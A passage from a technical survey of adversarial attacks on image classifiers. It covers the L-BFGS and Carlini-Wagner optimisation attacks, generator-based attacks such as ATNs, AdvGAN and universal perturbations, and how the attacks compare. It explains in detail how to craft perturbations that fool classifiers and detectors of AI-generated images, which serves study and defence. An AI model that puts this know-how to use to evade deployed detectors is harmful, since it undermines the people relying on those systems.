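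For example, suppose c = 1 and the loss has slopes of −0.4, −0.04 and −0.002 at three pixels. The pixels change by 0.2, 0.02 and 0.001, a range of 200 to 1, whereas FGSM would change all three equally. Even the third pixel changes, because a squared penalty becomes flatter as the change approaches zero, so any slope in the loss produces some change. A penalty on the sum of absolute changes, the L1 size, has the same slope right up to zero, so a pixel with too little influence on the loss would not change at all.

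Exact zeros mostly have other causes. As with FGSM, pixels that don't affect the loss don't change, and neither do black pixels that the attack would otherwise darken. Saving the image with 8 bits per value creates more zeros, because rounding removes changes smaller than half a step, such as the change of 0.001 in the example.

Rounding can also undo the attack. In *APE-GAN*, a study of a network that filters out perturbations, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017) stored their adversarial examples as floating-point numbers because converting them to ordinary image files seriously degraded them. Saving images as 8-bit files may therefore reduce both the number of changed pixels and the success rate measured in an experiment.

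### Three regimes of the cross-entropy gradient

The usual loss in this attack is cross-entropy, which behaves very differently at the start and end of a targeted attack. Ozbulak and colleagues proved a theorem about this difference.

Write zₘ for the logit of label m and pₘ for its probability. The cross-entropy loss for target t is −zₜ + log(Σₘ exp(zₘ)), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

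∇J = Σ pₘ·(∇zₘ − ∇zₜ), summed over all labels m other than t.

A step against this gradient raises the target's logit and lowers those of the other labels, with the most weight on the labels that are currently most probable. The weights add up to 1 − pₜ, so the gradient shrinks as the target's probability rises.

Ozbulak and colleagues divide the attack into three regimes, with a probability of 0.9 as the threshold:

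- While some other label r has a probability of at least 0.9, the gradient is close to ∇zᵣ − ∇zₜ. Each step lowers the current label and raises the target at nearly full strength.
- While no label reaches 0.9, the gradient is a mixture of several such differences, and the weights add up to less than 1.
- Once the target reaches 0.9, the gradient approaches zero.

With three labels, an attack might pass through these stages:

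| Stage | Original label | Target label | Third label | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.99 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| End | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The theorem gives the gradient in the last regime as zero, which is an approximation. At a target probability of 0.9, the total weight is still 0.1, and it falls smoothly but steeply as the probability rises. With only two labels, a margin of 5 between the logits leaves a weight of about 0.007. A margin of 20 leaves about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is below the level at which Ozbulak and colleagues expect single-precision arithmetic to lose the gradient.

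This limits how far an attack can push the margin. If the attacker takes plain gradient steps with a fixed multiplier and the logits change roughly linearly, each extra 2.3 of margin multiplies the total number of steps by about ten. L-BFGS can partly compensate by taking longer steps where the curvature is low, but the distance term still limits the perturbation, because the loss gradient eventually becomes too weak to outweigh the penalty for increasing it.

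Ozbulak and colleagues also showed the effect in two dimensions. They trained a small network to separate an inner ring of points from an outer one and mapped the size of each loss's gradient for moving a point inwards. The cross-entropy gradient disappeared well inside the target region, while the gradient of the target's logit, which does not pass through the softmax function, remained everywhere. Their ImageNet experiments compared the losses using simple gradient steps, without the L-BFGS solver or its search over c, so they did not test the complete attack.

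A weak gradient at the end of the optimisation is not a serious drawback for an attacker who only wants the smallest change, because the ideal result lies just across the decision boundary. In an ImageNet comparison that gave every loss the same amount of perturbation per step, cross-entropy needed the least total L2 change. The weak gradient matters when the attacker wants a wrong label with a large margin, for instance so that the adversarial image also fools another network.

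### The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner published their attack in 2016, before this theorem, but it removes the same limit. They kept the idea of adding a distance to a loss and replaced the loss with a difference between logits:

f(x') = max(max{Zᵢ(x') : i ≠ t} − Zₜ(x'), −κ).

Here Zᵢ is the logit of label i, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the labels other than the target. If that logit is 7 and the target's is 3, then f = 4. If the attack raises the target's logit to 8 and lowers the largest other logit to 6, the margin is 2. With κ = 0, f is now 0 and cannot fall further, so the attack can reduce the loss only by shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 5, f is −2 and can keep falling until the margin reaches 5.

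Below this limit, the gradient of f is the rival's logit gradient minus the target's. Cross-entropy gives almost the same direction in its first regime, when one rival holds nearly all the probability. But the gradient of f keeps its full weight until the margin reaches κ and then becomes zero, so the attacker can control the margin directly by choosing κ.

The complete L2 attack minimises

‖x' − x‖₂² + c·f(x'), where x' = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

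The attacker adjusts w, which can take any value, and the tanh function keeps x' between 0 and 1. This allows the use of Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks that has no built-in support for box constraints. Carlini and Wagner also considered clipping. Clipping the image after each step could disrupt an optimiser that carries momentum from earlier steps, while clipping inside the objective left any pixel past the limit with no gradient to bring it back.

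The change of variable makes pixels near the ends of the range slow to move, although the best solution remains the same. A small change in w changes the pixel by 2x'(1 − x') times as much, which is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel but only about 0.02 for one at 0.01. In practice, the choice between the change of variable and simple clipping after each step mattered little. With the logit loss, both gave almost the same average distance on MNIST.

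Because c now multiplies the loss, the attacker looks for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 Adam steps in each, or 200,000 steps per image. This was more than usually needed, since in 92% of cases Adam came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the attack's slowness to its extensive search, not to its loss. To reduce the risk of a poor local minimum, Carlini and Wagner also propose starting from several random points around the original image, none further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

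The perturbation has the same general structure as in the L-BFGS attack. When the search converges, the change to each unclipped pixel is proportional to how strongly that pixel raises the target class's score relative to that of the highest-scoring other class, and still nothing forces small changes to zero.

### What the logit loss improved

Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on 1,000 MNIST examples and described cross-entropy, the most common choice until then, as the worst. Cross-entropy did better in their results than this description suggests. For random targets, it succeeded every time, with an average distance about 25% greater than with the logit loss. A loss based directly on the target's probability, without the logarithm, succeeded only 55% of the time with the change of variable.

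They attribute the poor results to the tiny gradient near the original image, which means c has to be enormous to get the search moving. Once the image begins to change, the gradient grows rapidly, and the same c makes reaching the target label count far more than keeping the distance small. This explanation fits the loss based on raw probability, for which the average c was about a million. It fits cross-entropy less well. In the formula of Ozbulak and colleagues, the cross-entropy gradient is near its maximum at the start, because the logarithm cancels the tiny probability that would otherwise shrink it.

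The logit loss avoids the problem at both ends. Carlini and Wagner found that the target's logit changed almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial counterpart, with a correlation above 0.9. Because the loss changes at a nearly steady rate, a single value of c works from start to finish. The finding also gives some support to the linear view of adversarial examples, at least along the directions that attacks produce.

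Defensive distillation exposed a numerical weakness in the L-BFGS attack. The absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 482 per image in distilled networks, compared with 5.8 in ordinary ones. The target label's probability was often so small that it was rounded to zero, and L-BFGS stopped because it had no gradient to follow. It no longer failed when Carlini and Wagner gave it a loss based on the logits. The exact cross-entropy gradient should have been strong when the probability was that small, so the failure probably came from computing the probability before taking its logarithm. Either way, the networks seemed robust because the search failed, not because they lacked nearby adversarial examples.

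With κ = 0, the Carlini-Wagner attack produced the chosen label every time on the three undefended networks in the paper. These are its average L2 sizes for random targets, with the equivalent change per value:

| Dataset | Average L2 size | Root mean square change | In 8-bit steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.76 | 0.063 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.006 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet (299 × 299 pixels) | 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.5 |

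The MNIST value is in the same range as those of Szegedy and colleagues, but the networks were different, so it doesn't show which search is better. On ImageNet, the typical change is so small that rounding to 8 bits probably returns many pixel values to their originals. Carlini and Wagner rounded their images and, if an attack then failed, tried to repair it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. They counted only attacks that still worked afterwards.

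Shen and colleagues ran L-BFGS and the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack on all three datasets. L-BFGS produced wrong labels for about 93% of images on each dataset, and the Carlini-Wagner attack did so for 99.7% to 100%. They used different classifiers for different attacks, so some of the gap may come from the classifiers.

### Confidence and transfer

Raising κ widens the margin but makes the perturbation larger. A margin of 20 makes the target label about 485 million times as probable as the next most likely label. To test whether examples with wider margins transfer better, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data. The share of examples that fooled the second network rose steadily as κ increased from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second network was trained with defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

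κ is measured in logits, so the same value, such as κ = 20, may be harder to reach on one network than on another. Doubling every logit doubles the margin without changing any predicted label. Studies that compare perturbations at the same κ should therefore use the same network, or at least report the typical size of each network's logits.

κ also affects how much of a perturbation an image can lose before its label changes back. At κ = 0, the altered image lies close to the decision boundary, and undoing a small part of the change may be enough. At κ = 20, there is more to spare.

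### Other distances and later versions

Stating the attack as an optimisation problem makes it easy to change the distance measure or the definition of success. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a version of the L-BFGS attack that needs no target label. It uses a second image from another class and alters the original so that its hidden-layer activations resemble those of the second image, while limiting the largest change to any pixel.

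Carlini and Wagner adapted their L2 attack to the L∞ and L0 norms. For L∞, penalising only the largest change made the search oscillate, because reducing the change to one pixel left another as the largest. They instead penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold step by step. For L0, they ran the L2 attack repeatedly until it failed. After each successful run, they estimated how much each pixel's change had contributed, restored the pixel that contributed least and excluded it from later runs. For random targets, this left an average of 16 changed pixels on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 410 on ImageNet (less than 0.5% of the image). The changes were visible on MNIST, as one would expect when an attack changes so few pixels.

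The L2 attack is still in use, and its search can fail in ways that make a network look robust. *Tropical Bisectors and Carlini-Wagner Attacks* (2025) studies networks with a tropical layer, which replaces addition with taking the maximum and multiplication with addition. An earlier study had found these networks more resistant to the attack. The 2025 paper links this resistance to large differences in scale that make the search oscillate, and proposes a version of the attack adapted to the architecture. Some of the measured resistance may therefore come from the search failing to converge, as it did for L-BFGS on distilled networks.

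## Attacks that train a generator network

FGSM and the L-BFGS attack compute the perturbation for each image from scratch. A generator-based attack does most of its computation once, when it trains a network, the generator, on many images until the network's outputs fool the target classifier. The trained generator can then alter new images without gradients or access to the classifier.

During training, the attacker keeps the classifier's weights fixed and repeats these steps for one batch of images after another:

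1. The generator produces an altered version of each image.
2. The classifier computes its probabilities for the altered images.
3. A loss combines how far those probabilities are from the attacker's goal with how much each image has changed.
4. Backpropagation carries the gradient of this loss through the classifier to the altered pixels, and from there into the generator's weights.
5. The attacker adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

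FGSM uses a pixel gradient to change one image. Generator training uses the same kind of gradient to change the network's weights, which shape the perturbation of every later image. If training takes an hour and a per-image search takes ten seconds, the generator saves time only when attacking more than 360 images, ignoring its short forward passes.

### Why a shared network favours recurring patterns

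Suppose images A and B have two pixels each, their loss gradients are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and no pixel may change by more than 1. FGSM changes A by (1, 1) and B by (1, −1), and in the linear approximation the loss rises by 4 on each.

A generator that gives both images the same perturbation can raise the loss by 3 on each by increasing the first pixel. Changing the second pixel doesn't help, because it raises the loss on one image and lowers it by the same amount on the other. To gain the remaining 1 on each image, the generator has to distinguish A from B and move the second pixel in opposite directions, which takes capacity and training time. The gradient averaged over the batch is (3, 0), so the generator learns the shared part of the perturbation first.

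Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack*, state the difference formally. Attacking a single image means finding the change within the limit that maximises the loss on that image, while training a generator means finding one function, from some class, that maximises the average loss over all images. The results agree if the class includes a function that gives the best change for every image. They also prove that, under certain conditions, a neural network can approximate this ideal attack as closely as desired. The tendency towards shared patterns therefore comes from limited networks and limited training, and a larger generator could in principle overcome it.

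### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators, which they call ATNs, to make a classifier choose a fixed target label. If g is the generator and f(x) is the classifier's list of probabilities for image x, training minimises the sum over all training images of

β·L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x)).

L_X measures how much the image has changed in L2 distance. L_Y measures how far the classifier's output is from the attacker's goal, and without it the generator would learn to copy its input. The weight β sets how much similarity to the original image matters.

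Baluja and Fischer set the goal for L_Y with a reranking function, rather than using the obvious goal of probability 1 for the target and 0 for everything else. The function replaces the target's probability with α times the highest probability, with α set to 1.5, then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This moves the target to the top of the list and leaves the other labels in their original order.

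For example, suppose a classifier gives three labels the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the attacker wants the third label. The function replaces 0.1 with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The three values now add up to 1.8, and dividing each by this total gives 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. L_Y is the L2 distance between these values and the probabilities the classifier gives for the altered image.

This goal should require less change to the image, because the generator doesn't have to remove the evidence for the original label. An altered image that just meets the goal is also close to the decision boundary, because making the target 1.5 times as probable as the next most probable class requires a logit margin of only ln 1.5, or about 0.4.

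Baluja and Fischer built two kinds of ATN. A perturbation ATN computes tanh(x + G(x)), where G is the trained part, so G only has to supply a change to the original image x. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1, but it also compresses the image, and G has to learn to compensate. If G outputs zero, for example, a pixel at 1 becomes 0.76. An adversarial autoencoder (AAE) rebuilds the whole image. Because no autoencoder copies its input perfectly, an AAE's perturbation mixes adversarial changes with ordinary reconstruction errors.

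### ATNs on handwritten digits

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained a separate AAE for each of the ten target digits, against a classifier with 98.6% accuracy. They tried three generator architectures and three values of β, with these average success rates:

| Generator architecture | β = 0.010 | β = 0.005 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | 69.1% | 84.1% | 95.9% |
| Convolutional, then fully connected | 61.8% | 77.7% | 89.2% |
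| Convolutional encoder and decoder | 66.6% | 82.5% | 91.4% |

Lowering β made the attack more successful but the digits less faithful to the originals. At the highest β, Baluja and Fischer found no 0 that the generator could turn into a 1. As intended, the reranking kept the original label in second place in 92% to 98% of successful examples.

Unlike FGSM's grey speckle, the perturbations left the large empty areas of the background empty, and the digits mostly kept their shape. Typically, a patch of a light stroke became darker. In digits that the classifier now labelled as a 1, vertical parts often stood out more, but Baluja and Fischer found it harder to see a consistent pattern for other targets, such as 8.

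The generator probably contributes to the empty background, along with the attack. Nearly every training image has black borders, so an autoencoder learns to reproduce them early, and the flat ends of the tanh function make small deviations from pure black unlikely. The observation also comes from looking at images, which cannot establish how many of the darkened pixels are necessary to produce the wrong label.

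Baluja and Fischer ran another experiment that gives a rough idea of what the changes consist of, passing 1,000 digits through all ten AAEs. All ten succeeded on 283 digits when each AAE received the original image, and on 741 when each received the previous one's output, but in the second case most images were unrecognisable by the end. They explain that every pass weakened the original digit and added only a few new pixels, so later generators had less evidence to overcome.

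The examples transferred poorly. AAEs that succeeded 82.5% of the time against their own classifier succeeded only 7.7% to 28.9% of the time against four others. (The paper attributes these results to the second architecture in the table, but the 82.5% matches the third.) Even a classifier with the same architecture but different initial weights output the target label only 15.7% of the time. The small margin may be one reason, since Carlini and Wagner found that transfer improved as the margin grew. The test was also demanding because the other classifier had to output the attacker's label, not just any wrong one.

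Training against three classifiers at once, with the same β, raised success on the two classifiers left out of training from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%. This fits the earlier argument about averaging, because a change that works on only one of the three classifiers now contributes less to the training signal. However, if the labelling error is real, the generator architecture also differed in this comparison.

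### The two ATN designs on photographs

Baluja and Fischer then attacked Inception ResNet v2, at the time a leading ImageNet classifier. They trained 20 ATNs for four target labels and tested each on 1,000 images. The AAEs succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of images. The perturbation ATNs succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% when the target was binoculars, soccer ball or zebra, but on at most 0.2% when it was volcano. This failure is surprising because Baluja and Fischer had chosen the training settings using volcano as the target.

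Each perturbation ATN learned a single pattern and added it, almost unchanged, to every photograph, usually along an edge or in a corner. The rest of the photograph stayed close to the original. One network put part of a faint soccer ball in the lower left of every image. Baluja and Fischer suggest that a change in the corner is less likely to disturb the ranking of the other labels, which keeps L_Y low.

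The AAEs spread their changes over more of the image than the other design did and adapted them to its content. One AAE darkened the lines on the tarmac in a photograph of a space shuttle to make the classifier label it a zebra. Orange dots on a dog's face were enough to get the label "volcano". One architecture was used in both designs and behaved differently in each, so the architecture alone doesn't explain the contrast.

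The generator's architecture still affected how the perturbations looked. Generators with deconvolution layers, which enlarge a small internal representation into a full image, tended to produce checkerboard patterns. An AAE that used smooth resizing instead avoided the checkerboard but blurred the image. Some of the structure in a generated perturbation can therefore come from the generator's architecture rather than from the classifier.

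All the AAEs lost fine detail, and adversarial patterns often replaced it. For example, the area around the dog's face changed substantially, while the sky hardly changed. Baluja and Fischer argue that sharp edges are a good place for adversarial changes because the generator can't reproduce them exactly and incurs a penalty there anyway. This is only partly convincing, because if the penalty is a squared difference and the reconstruction errors are random, an added change increases the penalty as much on average near an edge as in the sky. The classifier may simply be more sensitive to changes around the face.

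### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, combined the attack with a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN trains a generator together with a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's output from real images. In their method, AdvGAN, the generator G outputs a perturbation, and the discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is unaltered. The complete loss is

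L = L_adv + α·L_GAN + β·L_hinge.

L_adv is low when the classifier chooses the target label. Xiao and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner logit loss for it, with κ = 0. The GAN term, averaged over images, is

L_GAN = log D(x) + log(1 − D(x + G(x))).

The discriminator's training raises this value, and the generator's training lowers it. If D gives an altered image a probability of 0.1 of being real, the second logarithm is about −0.1. If the generator improves and D gives 0.9, it falls to about −2.3. (The experiments used a version with squares instead of logarithms, which trains more stably.)

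The hinge term limits the L2 size:

L_hinge = max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c).

With the limit c set to 2, AdvGAN's loss penalises a perturbation of length 2.5 by 0.5 and does not penalise the length of one measuring 1.5. An ATN's similarity term penalises every change, however small. Below c, AdvGAN's loss directly discourages a useless change only if it helps the discriminator classify the image as altered.

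Xiao and colleagues tested the parts of the loss on MNIST, with every pixel change limited to 0.3:

| Loss | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| L_adv with a plain L2 penalty | 86.2% |
| L_adv with the hinge term | 91.1% |
| L_adv with the hinge term and the discriminator | 98.3% |

The plain L2 version resembles an ATN without the reranking function. The hinge plausibly improves on it because the generator can use its whole perturbation allowance without a penalty. The discriminator's contribution is harder to explain, since it adds a requirement unrelated to the classifier. The three losses may also have produced perturbations of different sizes within the same limit, which could explain some of the gain.

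Xiao and colleagues saw that the perturbations "somewhat highlighted" the original digit in MNIST images from a black-box version of the attack. This resembles the darkened strokes in the ATN images, although the two generators had different losses.

Fifty online workers were shown pairs of original and altered photographs and asked to choose the more realistic image in each. They chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, about what guessing would produce. But no pixel changed by more than 0.01, or about 2.5 intensity levels, and people might also have missed perturbations of that size from other attacks. The study therefore shows that the changes were hard to see, but not that the discriminator was the reason.

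Xiao and colleagues also tested AdvGAN on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers defended by adversarial training. Its examples succeeded 5.6% to 29.5% of the time, more often than FGSM's in 14 of 15 comparisons. The researchers did not tailor the attacks to the defences, so the evaluation was not adaptive.

### Counting the cost of training

AdvGAN needed less than 0.01 seconds to generate 1,000 adversarial examples, compared with 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for the optimisation attack. It can be faster than FGSM because it needs no backward pass. However, these times exclude training the generator.

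In a 2021 experiment on MNIST, described in *An Autoencoder-based Method for Targeted Attack on Deep Neural Network Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues trained an autoencoder called AE4DNN on 1,000 images with the digit 7 as the target. Training and generation together took about one minute, compared with about three minutes for L-BFGS and about 30 for the Carlini-Wagner attack on the same images. The trained autoencoder then processed 10,000 new images in 1.6 seconds. An attacker who wants all ten digits as targets has to train ten autoencoders, so the initial advantage over L-BFGS depends on the number of targets and images.

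AE4DNN is an AAE whose loss replaces the reranking goal with the cross-entropy for the target label, so training keeps pushing the target's probability towards 1. Nguyen and colleagues compared the two losses at similar perturbation sizes. In the most favourable setting for AE4DNN, 67.7% of its outputs for new images succeeded, compared with 39% for the AAE, at average L2 sizes of 6.38 and 6.28 respectively. AE4DNN's examples also transferred better to four other networks, though the rate on one of them, LeNet-5, was only 18.1%, compared with 6.4% for the AAE. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to AE4DNN depending less on the classifier's original probabilities. A wider margin for the target label is another plausible reason.

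The gain in speed came with larger perturbations. An L2 size of 6.38 is more than three times the average that Carlini and Wagner reported for MNIST, on a different network. In Nguyen and colleagues' own Carlini-Wagner results, the perturbations were even larger, with L2 sizes of 13.4 to 15.1. Their description of the attack includes the logit loss but no distance term, which may explain the unusually large changes. The comparison with L-BFGS is more informative. Sizes ranged from 3.85 to 6.34 for AE4DNN and from 2.34 to 7.4 for L-BFGS, so the two ranges overlapped.

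### Generators of universal perturbations

Some generators take only random numbers as input and turn them into a universal perturbation, a single pattern that can be added to any image. Training rewards only what works across the dataset, so these patterns show most clearly what different images have in common for a classifier.

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the generator an image of random noise and scaled its output to keep it within a fixed size limit. They criticised ATNs for lacking such a limit, since a penalty on size doesn't guarantee that each perturbation is small. Their scaling multiplies the whole pattern δ by min(1, ε/‖δ‖), where ε is the limit. If the limit is an L∞ size of 10 and the largest change is 40, every change shrinks to a quarter, whereas clipping would only reduce changes above 10 to 10. Scaling a pattern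 with one high peak therefore leaves most of its changes far below the limit, which favours patterns that are equally strong everywhere.

The table shows the share of ImageNet validation images whose label changed, alongside results from the earlier iterative method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. Sizes are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Size limit | Classifier | Trained generator | Iterative method |
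|---|---|---|---|
| L2 = 2000 | VGG-16 | 93.9% | 90.3% |
| L2 = 2000 | VGG-19 | 94.9% | 84.5% |
| L2 = 2000 | ResNet-152 | 79.5% | 88.5% |
| L∞ = 10 | VGG-16 | 83.7% | 78.8% |
| L∞ = 10 | VGG-19 | 80.1% | 77.8% |
| L∞ = 10 | Inception (v3 and v1) | 82.7% | 78.9% |

The generator did better in five of the six rows, although the Inception row compares different versions of the network.

The pattern depended on the norm. Under the L2 limit, the generator concentrated the change in a bird-like shape at the top left. Poursaeed and colleagues suggest that this shape fooled the classifier on the most images. Under the L∞ limit, the generator changed each pixel by the maximum amount allowed, much as FGSM does.

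For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, changing every value by 10 produces a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 3,880. The L2 limit of 2,000 is roughly half that, yet the L2 perturbations fooled both VGG networks more often. Concentrating the change in a meaningful shape may be more efficient, but Poursaeed and colleagues also used a different generator architecture for each norm.

Targeted universal perturbations contained shapes that resembled the target. A single pattern with an L∞ norm of 10 made Inception v3 classify 74.1% of images as soccer balls, and the average success rate over ten randomly chosen targets was 52.0%. When the generator made a separate perturbation for each image, the average rose to 89.1%. These image-specific perturbations had features of both the target and the original image.

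In untargeted attacks at the same L∞ limit of 10, image-dependent generators did much better than universal patterns only on Inception v3, where they changed the label of 98.3% of images, compared with 82.7%. On VGG-19 they reached 84.1%, compared with 80.1%, and on VGG-16 they did slightly worse, with 80.8% compared with 83.7%. Poursaeed and colleagues observed that the image-dependent generators settled on simple patterns that worked for most images. An image-dependent generator could output the universal pattern for every image, so the lower result on VGG-16 must come from training. Together with the corner patterns of the perturbation ATNs, these results are good evidence that trained generators tend towards shared patterns even when they could tailor the perturbation to each image.

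Perturbations trained on one network often worked on a similar one. The L2 perturbation for VGG-16 changed the label of 89.6% of images on VGG-19 but only 52.2% on ResNet-152, and the ResNet-152 perturbation changed the label of 31.9% on VGG-16. These rates are much higher than those of the MNIST ATNs, but any change of label counted as a success here.

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator and found that it made the results worse, the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues reported for AdvGAN. This may be because AdvGAN produces a separate perturbation for each image, and it is much harder to make one fixed pattern look natural on every image.

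In *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, Hayes and Danezis (2017) asked whether such a generator learns one pattern or many. Their generator took 100 random numbers as input. While training it against VGG-19, they compared pairs of outputs using structural similarity, a measure that is 1 for identical images. The patterns grew more alike in structure, but their similarity never rose above 0.8, and the pixel-by-pixel differences kept increasing. On CIFAR-10, a generator that produced varied patterns fooled classifiers about as often as one trained on a single fixed input. A classifier therefore has many universal perturbations, which seem to be variations on a common structure.

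In this work, *universal* means universal for one kind of data. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) presents a generator intended not to depend on the data distribution, and reports high transfer rates. Its generator produces the adversarial image directly, while the generators of Poursaeed and colleagues and of Hayes and Danezis produce a perturbation to add to the image.

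### AdvGAN's successors and generators of 2026

Later versions of AdvGAN are mainly meant to improve transfer. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) changes the gradient that trains the generator, based on the idea that networks trained on similar data are still sensitive to different spatial frequencies. For each altered image, the method makes several copies with added noise and randomly rescaled frequency components, averages the classifier's gradients over these copies, and keeps only the signs.

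The averaging favours changes that still work when the frequency content shifts, which should make the perturbation less specific to one network. Using signs, as in FGSM, makes the adversarial signal to the generator equally strong at every pixel, however little that pixel affects the loss. The final perturbation need not change every pixel by the same amount, because it is produced by the generator's weights, which are also trained against the discriminator.

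Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PAR-AdvGAN*, build the perturbation in several passes. They noticed that feeding AdvGAN's output back into it makes the perturbation grow quickly, because the generator treats each altered image as a new original. In their version, the generator receives both the current image and the original, and each pass adds a further change:

xₜ = Clip(xₜ₋₁ + G(xₜ₋₁, x₀)).

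Training penalises both the L2 size of each step and the L2 distance from the original image. The distance penalty is useful because ten small steps in the same direction each add little to the step penalty but together take the image far away. The step penalty discourages a large step that the next one cancels, which is wasted but leaves the distance unchanged. As in the basic iterative method, later passes can correct earlier ones.

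PAR-AdvGAN's gain over AdvGAN was greatest for small perturbations. With Inception v3 as the network used for training, PAR-AdvGAN fooled seven other networks 55.6% of the time on average, compared with 31.0% for AdvGAN at a similar perturbation size. For the largest perturbations in that comparison, the rates were 72.8% for PAR-AdvGAN and 63.8% for AdvGAN. AdvGAN sometimes did better. With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the training network, it reached 73.7% in the largest perturbation setting, compared with 57.2% for PAR-AdvGAN. That comparison omits the exact perturbation sizes, so AdvGAN may have done better only because it changed the images more.

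PAR-AdvGAN processed 335.5 images per second on Inception v3, compared with 176.5 for FGSM. On the slower Inception-ResNet-v2, FGSM fell to 76.1 because it needs that network's gradients, while PAR-AdvGAN stayed at 332.8. Its speed advantage over FGSM therefore grows with the size of the classifier. At least on Inception v3, that advantage is well below the sixfold or greater one reported for the original AdvGAN.

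*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, finds that attacks using diffusion models or other pretrained image generators tend to produce more natural-looking changes. These models already contain information about what images look like, which AdvGAN's discriminator has to learn during the attack's training. *GENADA* (2026) extends trained attacks to time series, using a generator trained to output perturbations that transfer between models.

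*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trains a reusable attack against detectors of AI-generated images. In most cases, an attack trained on pictures from one image generator also worked on pictures from another. According to the paper, this suggests that the attack often learns detector weaknesses common to many kinds of image.

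## Measured differences between the attacks

A comparison of two attacks has to hold something equal, such as the step size or the amount of change to the image, and this choice can determine which attack looks better. Ozbulak and colleagues showed this with 1,000 adversarial ImageNet examples per attack and a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

They put every attack into one common update rule. Each iteration adds α·P to the image and keeps the pixel values in their valid range. P is the direction that the attack's loss supplies, and α is a multiplier. They tried four sources for P:

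- the cross-entropy gradient, as in the L-BFGS attack
- the sign of that gradient, as in the iterative version of FGSM
- the gradient of the target label's logit
- a combination of the logit gradients of the target and its strongest rival, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a margin of 20.

In the first experiment, α was 0.0005 for every attack. In the second, Ozbulak and colleagues rescaled α at each step so that the absolute changes to all pixel values added up to 5. The table gives the average number of iterations before the network predicted the target label.

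| Source of the step | Equal multiplier | Equal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 114 | 55 |
| Sign of cross-entropy | 80 | 116 |
| Target logit | 134 | 80 |
| Target and rival logits | 126 | 95 |

The signed gradient went from fastest to slowest. The earlier three-pixel classifier, with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, shows why. With a multiplier of 0.01, a gradient step raises the score by 0.003 and a signed step raises it by 0.008, so reaching the required 0.08 takes 27 gradient steps or 10 signed ones. But each signed step changes the pixels by 0.03 in total, compared with 0.008 for a gradient step. If every step may change the pixels by 0.01 in total, it takes 22 gradient steps or 30 signed ones, because a third of each signed step's change goes to the pixel with weight 0.1, which has little effect on the score.

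On a real network, most gradient entries are far smaller than 1, so taking the sign enlarges them much more than in this example. The cross-entropy gradient also shrinks as the target becomes more probable, which slows an attack that multiplies the gradient by a fixed number. Rescaling every step prevents this slowdown.

The second ranking, in which signed steps are inefficient, depends on measuring change as a sum of absolute values. If the attacks had to have the same L∞ size instead, the signed step would raise the score more in the three-pixel example, by 0.8 per unit compared with 0.6 for the gradient. Ozbulak and colleagues also found that signed steps produced much smaller L∞ sizes than the other losses.

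The exact iteration counts are harder to explain than the reversal. On a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a signed step with α = 0.0005 changes the pixel values by a total of about 75, which is 15 times the limit in the second experiment, or five times if the limit applies to each colour channel separately. If 80 of these larger steps were necessary, 116 of the smaller ones should not have been enough. Small steps follow a changing gradient more closely, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so the ratios between the counts are less reliable than their order.

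The number of steps does not determine the size of the final perturbation, because later steps can undo earlier ones. The two-logit loss needed more iterations than the single-logit loss but produced a smaller final perturbation. More importantly, the experiments compare losses, not complete attacks, so they do not test the original L-BFGS algorithm.

For the undated poster *Perturbation Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in the Spatial Domain*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve made 1,000 low-confidence examples with each method on ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks. L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner perturbations had the same average size (5.7%, in a unit the poster doesn't define). Yet the Carlini-Wagner examples fooled AlexNet 51% of the time and ResNet-152 25% of the time, compared with 32% and 9% for L-BFGS. The poster reports that each method has its own spatial pattern and that examples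 transfer better when the changes focus on the main object. Differences in margin could also have contributed, even among low-confidence examples.

### Identifying the attack from the perturbation

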